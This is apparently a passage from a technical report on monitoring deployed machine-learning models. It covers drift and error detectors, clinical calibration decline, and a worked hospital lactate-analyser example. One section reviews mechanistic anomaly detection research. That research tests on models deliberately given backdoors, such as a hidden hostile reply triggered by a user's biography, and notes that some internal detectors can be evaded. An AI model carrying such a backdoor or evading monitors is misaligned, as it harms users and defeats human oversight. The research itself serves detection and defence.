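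When errors are rare, even a classifier with a respectable AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. Only 0.2 per cent of the logic steps were wrong. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the wrong steps, the classifier also flagged 79 per cent of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 of the 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms.

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on the school maths problems, below the best output-based score, and one trained on logic scored 0.44, worse than chance. Training on all three tasks gave 0.91 on arithmetic, 0.71 on school maths and 0.65 on logic. A team would therefore need labelled errors from each task it wants to monitor.

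The classifier also relied less on the circuit's structure than its name implies. On arithmetic, removing the numbers that describe how features connect lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the numbers that describe the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.88. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the method mainly reduces each circuit to summary statistics.

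In one case, though, Zhao and colleagues explained an error as well as detecting it. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the error through the graph to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again, it added 14 and 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. This meets Woodward's standard, because an intervention on the supposed cause removed the error. The classifier's score located the bad step, but the explanation came from tracing and suppressing the feature. Zhao and colleagues consider the method to require too much computation for routine checking.

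*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to short programs by the small model Gemma-2-2B, with GPT-4o judging whether each line was correct. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python (0.51 for the best alternative), 0.68 for Java (0.58) and 0.72 for C++ (0.59). None of the alternatives was a trained probe. Most of the signal disappeared in transfer between programming languages, where AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, although the paper describes the transfer as robust. He, Zhao and colleagues also corrected a faulty search program by suppressing one feature.

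Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They used a classifier on the models' attribution graphs to judge whether an answer was right. It was 11.5 per cent more accurate, on average, than asking the model itself, which was the only method they compared it with. The graphs for wrong answers showed less early processing of the question and more reliance on retrieved text that superficially matched it.

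Guo and colleagues then tested this diagnosis by strengthening the model's attention to the question and weakening its early attention to the documents. On 667 questions with some misleading passages, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, reducing the number of errors from about 290 to about 256. The pattern therefore probably causes some of the errors, but the result does not identify which ones, and the intervention may also have made some correct answers wrong.

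A graph's general shape may not reveal what kind of failure occurred. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on realistic tests of instruction-following, programming and maths, with detailed graphs for 23 of them. No single measure of graph structure clearly separated the failures into groups.

When many labelled errors from the same task are available, a trained internal signal is usually the best choice. On an unfamiliar task, output confidence or agreement between samples is safer because it does not depend on patterns from past errors. These experiments on wrong answers did not test distance from the training data, but Anthony and Kamnitsas found it worse than confidence at detecting wrong diagnoses.

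### Checking whether the usual reason applies

Failure detection counts a correct output as a success even if the model reached it for a bad reason, as when a medical classifier relied on a ruler in the photograph. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual internal processes whether or not the output is right. It combines the two approaches in this report because it compares new cases with reference cases, as a drift monitor does, but tries to compare the model's computation instead of the data.

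Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could predict the same picture because a thief will leave a convincing fake.

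1. Take a set of trusted cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, and find the mechanistic explanation for the model's predictions on them. This is the normal reason.
2. For a new case with the same prediction, test whether that explanation still accounts for it.

Let f(x) be the model's output and E[f] its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector measures how much of f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for.

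In the credit example, suppose the average score is 0 and every trusted refusal came from a high debt ratio combined with missed payments. A new applicant has neither problem but scores 0.5 because a hidden unit responds to their postcode. The normal reasons account for none of that 0.5, so the detector should raise an alarm, even if nothing about the applicant looks unusual. Another applicant has a record debt ratio and several missed payments. An ordinary anomaly detector would flag this person, even though the model refused them for the normal reason. ARC likewise notes that a model can handle an ordinary input abnormally and an outlier normally.

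The first step is the hard one. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations for a large model might be impossible. Working detectors therefore skip the explanation and look for statistical signs that the model is processing a case differently.

### Tests on quirky and backdoored models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two groups on harder questions with new names.

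Most detectors measured how far a case's activations, or the estimated effects of internal components, were from those on the trusted questions. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC and the best detector's AUROC for four of the ten tasks with reported results.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
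| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked well on every task and model. The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on the other tasks, results were mixed for Mistral and averaged close to chance for Llama. Llama had learned the faulty rules for both city populations and sentiment, so the detectors had unusual behaviour to find. The population test was especially hard because the correct answers also changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones.

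It is also doubtful that the successful detectors were responding to the faulty reasoning. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, so the detectors were probably recognising the name. On one arithmetic task, they scored well for Mistral even though the name hardly affected its answers.

An alarm from such a detector also doesn't mean that the output is wrong. The faulty rules sometimes gave the right answer, and detectors separated the two groups about as well in those cases. For one detector on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.84 when the faulty rule's answer was right and 0.81 when it was wrong.

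*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a form of influence, the measure that links a prediction to training examples, but applies it to a small trusted set. Its main test uses backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a model might label any picture containing a small checkerboard pattern as an aeroplane. The method has three steps.

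1. Make many small random changes to the model's parameters, staying close to their trained values.
2. After each change, record the loss on the trusted cases and on the new case, using the model's original prediction as the new case's label.
3. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together. A weak correlation triggers an alarm.

If the model recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detection raises the loss on both. But if it labels the second picture an aeroplane because of the checkerboard, there is little reason to expect the two losses to move together.

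The researchers measured success by the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in normal accuracy) + 1] / 2.

Suppose a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 98 to 8 per cent and lowers normal accuracy by 4 points. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing.

On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image models, the method's average DER was 0.93 when attackers had altered 5 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. When they altered only 0.1 per cent, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the score for doing nothing. Keenan and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest DER, which an operator could not do without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

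The method did well against distance scores on language models. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for two versions of Mahalanobis distance on the activations. However, the hostile behaviour was planted, so the test does not show which signal would better detect ordinary wrong answers. The new method also needs many runs of the model, and trusted cases in which people can vouch for the reasoning as well as the output. Some internal detectors can be evaded, because a model can behave abnormally while its activations look normal.

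### Is unusual processing an explanation?

One can reasonably argue that these alarms are partial explanations. They depend on how the model handles a case, so they can differ between two models that receive the same data, while per-feature shift scores cannot. If ARC's plan worked, an alarm would also rule out the explanation that covers the trusted cases. Keenan and colleagues found that their correlations separated two backdoors in the same language model, so the method can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that nobody has identified.

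But learning that the usual reason does not apply does not reveal the actual reason. In the postcode example, the officer could learn nothing about postcodes from a weak correlation with past refusals. Somebody would still have to find the hidden unit, set it to zero and check whether the refusal became an approval. Keenan and colleagues describe mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to find cases that interpretability methods should then examine.

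Current detectors are therefore best understood as anomaly scores for the model's processing. They are probably more relevant than anomaly scores for the inputs, but they also depend on reference data. If the trusted reference set contained no students, a detector could raise an alarm even when the model assessed a student sensibly.

The opposite mistake, failing to flag a wrong output, is more dangerous. A detector that used the hospital records as its trusted set would classify the pneumonia model's lower risk scores for asthma patients as normal. If the hospital began using the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, those scores would be wrong, but the detector would not flag them.

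## What can an operator conclude when one of these scores fires?

An operator who gets an alert can ignore it, investigate it, retrain the model or stop using it. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, who ignored many alerts. Teams often put alerts on every feature and prediction, and these fired even when the models were performing adequately. One engineer estimated that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in several years that had justified getting up at night. Another said that nobody knows where to set the thresholds.

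Experienced engineers still preferred to see the alerts and filter them themselves, because someone who knows how the system usually behaves can learn something about its state even from a false alarm. New colleagues found this hard, and at one company they shadowed someone else's shifts until they had learned the patterns.

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who also complained of false alarms. About 40 per cent needed three days or more to find and fix a problem, and retraining was a common response to drift. When Naveed and colleagues asked what monitoring tools should do better, explanations of problems and their causes made up 7 per cent of the answers, the smallest share, compared with 19 per cent for automatic set-up.

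The main difficulty is interpreting a change, not detecting it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, one of whom said of the monitored numbers that "they naturally go up or down". One team waits until several signals change together, such as the number of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. It once saw predictions shift for every group of customers at once, which suggested an internal fault, and traced the shift to an outage in an upstream system. It had also retrained models on data from temporary events, and accuracy fell when the events ended. None of the participants used causal graphs to attribute shifts, so these teams were not using the methods that divide a fall in accuracy among its causes.

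In their 2026 paper on the failed join, Leest and colleagues write that drift and data-quality measures have a "weak correlation with actual performance loss". They cite the focus groups and the interviews by Shankar and colleagues, but neither study measured a correlation. In both, engineers reported that most alarms turned out not to signal a problem, but engineers who ignore alarms and get labels late would miss some harmful shifts. The 14-dataset experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because it compared alarms with known changes in accuracy.

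### Evidence from hospitals

Many hospitals have no alarm to interpret. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58 per cent of US hospitals monitored AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those lacked continuous drift detection.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical models at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time, but their calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes, got worse. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. For a model that warns of deteriorating patients, the slope fell from 1.01 in validation to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78, so a team that monitored only AUROC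 would have noticed the problem late.

Missing inputs tracked this decline much better than changes in the patient population did. Across the four models, the standardised coefficients linking missing inputs to the calibration slope were between −0.21 and −0.42, while those for changes in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none of the latter differed clearly from zero. These are associations from one organisation, and another change on the wards could have caused both the missing data and the poor calibration. But a monitor can count missing and late inputs immediately, whereas the outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to arrive.

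New equipment doesn't always register as a shift, although *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* lists new laboratory hardware among the things that can make predictions fail. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, the researchers' detector found no shift. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered BNP and D-dimer tests, which they use to look for heart failure and blood clots. After those shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An operator who checked only the equipment would have missed this harmful change in test ordering.

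### Should an alarm trigger retraining?

Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. They report that updating after an alarm raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, but the paper reports that it scored 0.75 to 0.87 for several groups of diagnoses on test data from 2019 and 2020. The 0.44 figure is therefore probably a mistake, although updating may still have helped.

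Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested the benefit of alarms more systematically. They used stream-learning models, which predict each case and then learn from its correct label. Each alarm from a drift detector reset the model, which then had to start learning again. They generated 2,000 artificial streams, 500 from each of four standard generators. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one abrupt concept shift near the middle. They combined three kinds of model with three detectors. For comparison, they also ran the models with no detector and with a perfect detector, which raised its alarm exactly at the shift.

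Resetting clearly helped on the Sine streams, where the shift swaps the labels and makes most of what the model has learned wrong. It also helped on the Agrawal streams. On the SEA streams, where the shift is mild, models made more errors when the detector found the shift than when it missed it, and having no detector was about as good as having a perfect one. On the RandomRBF streams, the result depended on the kind of model.

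The table counts the combinations of stream, model and detector in which each quantity was significantly correlated with the model's error rate.

| As this increased | Error rose | Error fell | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Distance between the shift and the first alarm | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of correct alarms | 12 | 2 | 15 |

Whether a reset helps depends on how severe the shift is. Suppose a model makes 20 extra errors while it relearns after a reset. If the shift would have caused 100 errors in the old model, resetting prevents a net 80 errors. If the shift would have caused only 5, resetting adds a net 15. A reset after a false alarm adds all 20.

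The correlations with false alarms may overstate the harm, because some detectors usually monitor the model's own errors. A stream that is hard to learn could then cause both the errors and the false alarms. The comparison with the perfect detector avoids this problem. The streams were also short, so a reset model had little time to recover. Each correct label arrived immediately, which rarely happens in a bank or a hospital.

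Even a correct alarm about rising errors may give no reason to retrain. Vaquet and Hinder cite their earlier work on shifts that make data noisier without changing the best prediction rule. For example, if clerks start to record more outcomes wrongly, the measured error rate rises, but the model has no new rule to learn, and resetting it would only discard what it has learned.

### An alarm at a hospital

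Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need intensive care within two days. The model flags every patient with a predicted risk above 0.20, and a rapid-response team reviews them. In the reference data, the model flags 10 per cent of patients and has an error rate of 10 per cent, counting both unnecessary flags and missed patients. The hospital will tolerate an error rate of up to 15 per cent.

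On Monday, the monitor shows a PSI of 0.38 for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Every other feature is below 0.05. Over the past week, the model has flagged 90 of the 600 patients it assessed, when 60 would be normal.

With ten bins and 600 patients, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.015, so the recorded lactate values have almost certainly changed. The operator cannot yet conclude that patients are sicker, that lactate caused the extra flags or that any flag is wrong. The easiest next step is to check where the numbers come from. Lactate rose on every ward on the same day, which suggests a change in measurement. The laboratory confirms that it installed a new analyser that morning. Technicians test 20 samples on both machines, and the new one reads about 0.5 mmol/L higher.

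The new analyser may well be more accurate than the old one, but this makes no difference to the model, because its response to a lactate of 2.5 comes from training on the old analyser's readings.

A doctor asks about a patient whom the model has given a risk of 0.27. The anomaly attribution assigns 70 per cent of this patient's unusualness to a lactate of 3.0, so the operator can conclude that lactate is the main thing separating this patient from the reference patients. But the attribution would be the same if the patient's lactate really were 3.0 on the old analyser's scale, and it doesn't show that the risk model uses lactate at all. The operator can rerun the model in a few seconds with a lactate of 2.5, the equivalent on the old scale. The risk falls to 0.18, below the threshold, so the new analyser explains why the model flagged this patient. The flag may still have been right, because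 the patient could deteriorate anyway.

The screen also shows five similar past patients, four of whom went to intensive care. These examples cannot independently confirm the score, because the software searched for them using the same inflated lactate value. When the operator repeats the search with a lactate value of 2.5, it returns five different patients, one of whom needed intensive care. Even if the original five were a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent.

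The operator then subtracts 0.5 from all 600 lactate values and reruns the model, which now flags 63 patients. Twenty-seven patients lose their flags and nobody gains one, so the analyser accounts for 27 of the 30 extra flags. The other three are well within normal week-to-week variation. This explains why the model flagged more patients that week, but the operator would need the patients' outcomes to tell whether the model has become less accurate.

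### What 50 labels can establish

Doctors check the outcomes of 50 patients, chosen at random from the 600, and find that the model was wrong about eight. That is an error rate of 16 per cent, above both the usual 10 per cent and the limit of 15. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 29 per cent, so the model's true error rate could still be 10 per cent, or almost three times that.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should make such decisions with formal tests whose error rates are known. They cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They would test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated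 margin τ. If M₀ is the model's accuracy before deployment and M₁ its accuracy now, the hypotheses for the performance test are

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

Keeping the two tests separate prevents an operator from treating a shift as proof of harm. However, Dolin and colleagues write that the hospital should accept H₀ whenever the evidence against it is insufficient, and that the test is useful for demonstrating sustained performance. This is a mistake when the hospital has few labels, because the test can easily miss a real decline. In this example τ is five points, and if we treat the old error rate as exact, the hospital needs at least 13 errors among 50 patients to reject H₀ at the 5 per cent level. A model whose error rate had doubled to 20 per cent would make that many errors only 19 per cent of the time, so the hospital would usually accept that a failing model was fine.

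To show that the model is still acceptable, the hospital has to reject the hypothesis that the error rate is 15 per cent or more. It can do so only if the doctors find three errors or fewer, which would happen 25 per cent of the time even if the model had not got worse. The doctors found eight errors, and any result from 4 to 12 leaves both possibilities open.

The hospital can learn more about the analyser's effect by labelling the 27 patients whose flags disappeared. For the other 573, the model makes the same decision with either lactate value, so the new analyser cannot have added or removed any errors. It therefore changed the week's error rate by at most 27/600, or 4.5 percentage points. Suppose 25 of the 27 did not need intensive care and two did. Correcting the lactate values would have avoided 25 unnecessary reviews but missed two patients, for a net reduction of 23 errors, or 3.8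 percentage points.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the hospital weighs an unnecessary review against a missed patient. In the music-streaming example, replacing stale activity data lowered F1 because of a similar trade-off. According to Leest and colleagues, the model's warnings were right more often but identified fewer of the users who were leaving.

The labels have another weakness, because the response team reviewed these patients. If its treatment kept some of them out of intensive care, the hospital would wrongly count their flags as errors. Some companies in the 2025 focus groups deal with this by deliberately not acting on their predictions for a small share of cases, but a hospital could hardly withhold a review from patients it believed to be in danger.

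The operator decides to convert lactate values to the old scale before they reach the model, and to lower the threshold slightly if doctors think missing two such patients is unacceptable. The team still reviews everyone already flagged. Retraining on one week of data would be a poor choice because only about 30 patients a week need intensive care, and the model would be wrong again if the laboratory recalibrated the machine. The shift was benign by the hospital's own margin because it added less than five points to the error rate, but 25 unnecessary reviews a week are enough reason to correct it.

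The random sample is still worth extending, because the other 573 predictions could contain errors from a cause that nobody has found. One organisation in the study by Shankar and colleagues pays freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. At that rate, the hospital would have 400 labels in 20 days. If the true error rate were 10 per cent, the confidence interval would then run from about 7 to 13 per cent, which would rule out an error rate of 15 per cent.

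### Which action each output supports

The table includes the checks from the hospital example alongside the scores that might prompt them.

| Output | Question it answers | Action it supports | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-feature shift score | Input: which feature's distribution has changed? | Inspect the source of that feature | Blaming the feature for changed or wrong predictions |
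| Drift multiplied by importance | Input, weighted by how much the model normally uses each feature | Choose which features to restore first | Taking the top feature as the cause |
| Attribution drift | Output, in part: which features now contribute differently? | Compare predictions with the old and new values | Assuming that accuracy has fallen, or that it hasn't if nothing moved |
| Anomaly score | Input: how unusual is this case? | Ask a person to check the record | Assuming that the prediction is wrong |
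| Anomaly attribution | Input: which details make the case unusual? | Recheck those values and rerun the model | Reading it as the reason for the prediction |
| Nearest training examples | None of the four: which past cases look similar? | Look for wrong labels and gaps in the training data | Treating the examples' outcomes as the model's reasons or as a risk estimate |
| Confidence or a trained probe | None of the four: which outputs are most likely to be wrong? | Send doubtful outputs for review | Treating a warning as a diagnosis |
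| Mechanistic anomaly score | Mechanism, in part: is the model processing this case unusually? | Select cases for closer study | Assuming that unusual processing is faulty, or that normal processing is right |
| Rerun with old values restored | Output: did this change alter the prediction? | Repair or convert the input | Assuming that the altered prediction was wrong |
| Random sample of labelled cases | How often is the model wrong? | Keep, restrict or withdraw the model | Taking a lack of proof of harm as proof of safety |
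| Circuit tested by intervention | Mechanism: which internal steps produced the output? | Debug the model | Overlooking causes outside the model |
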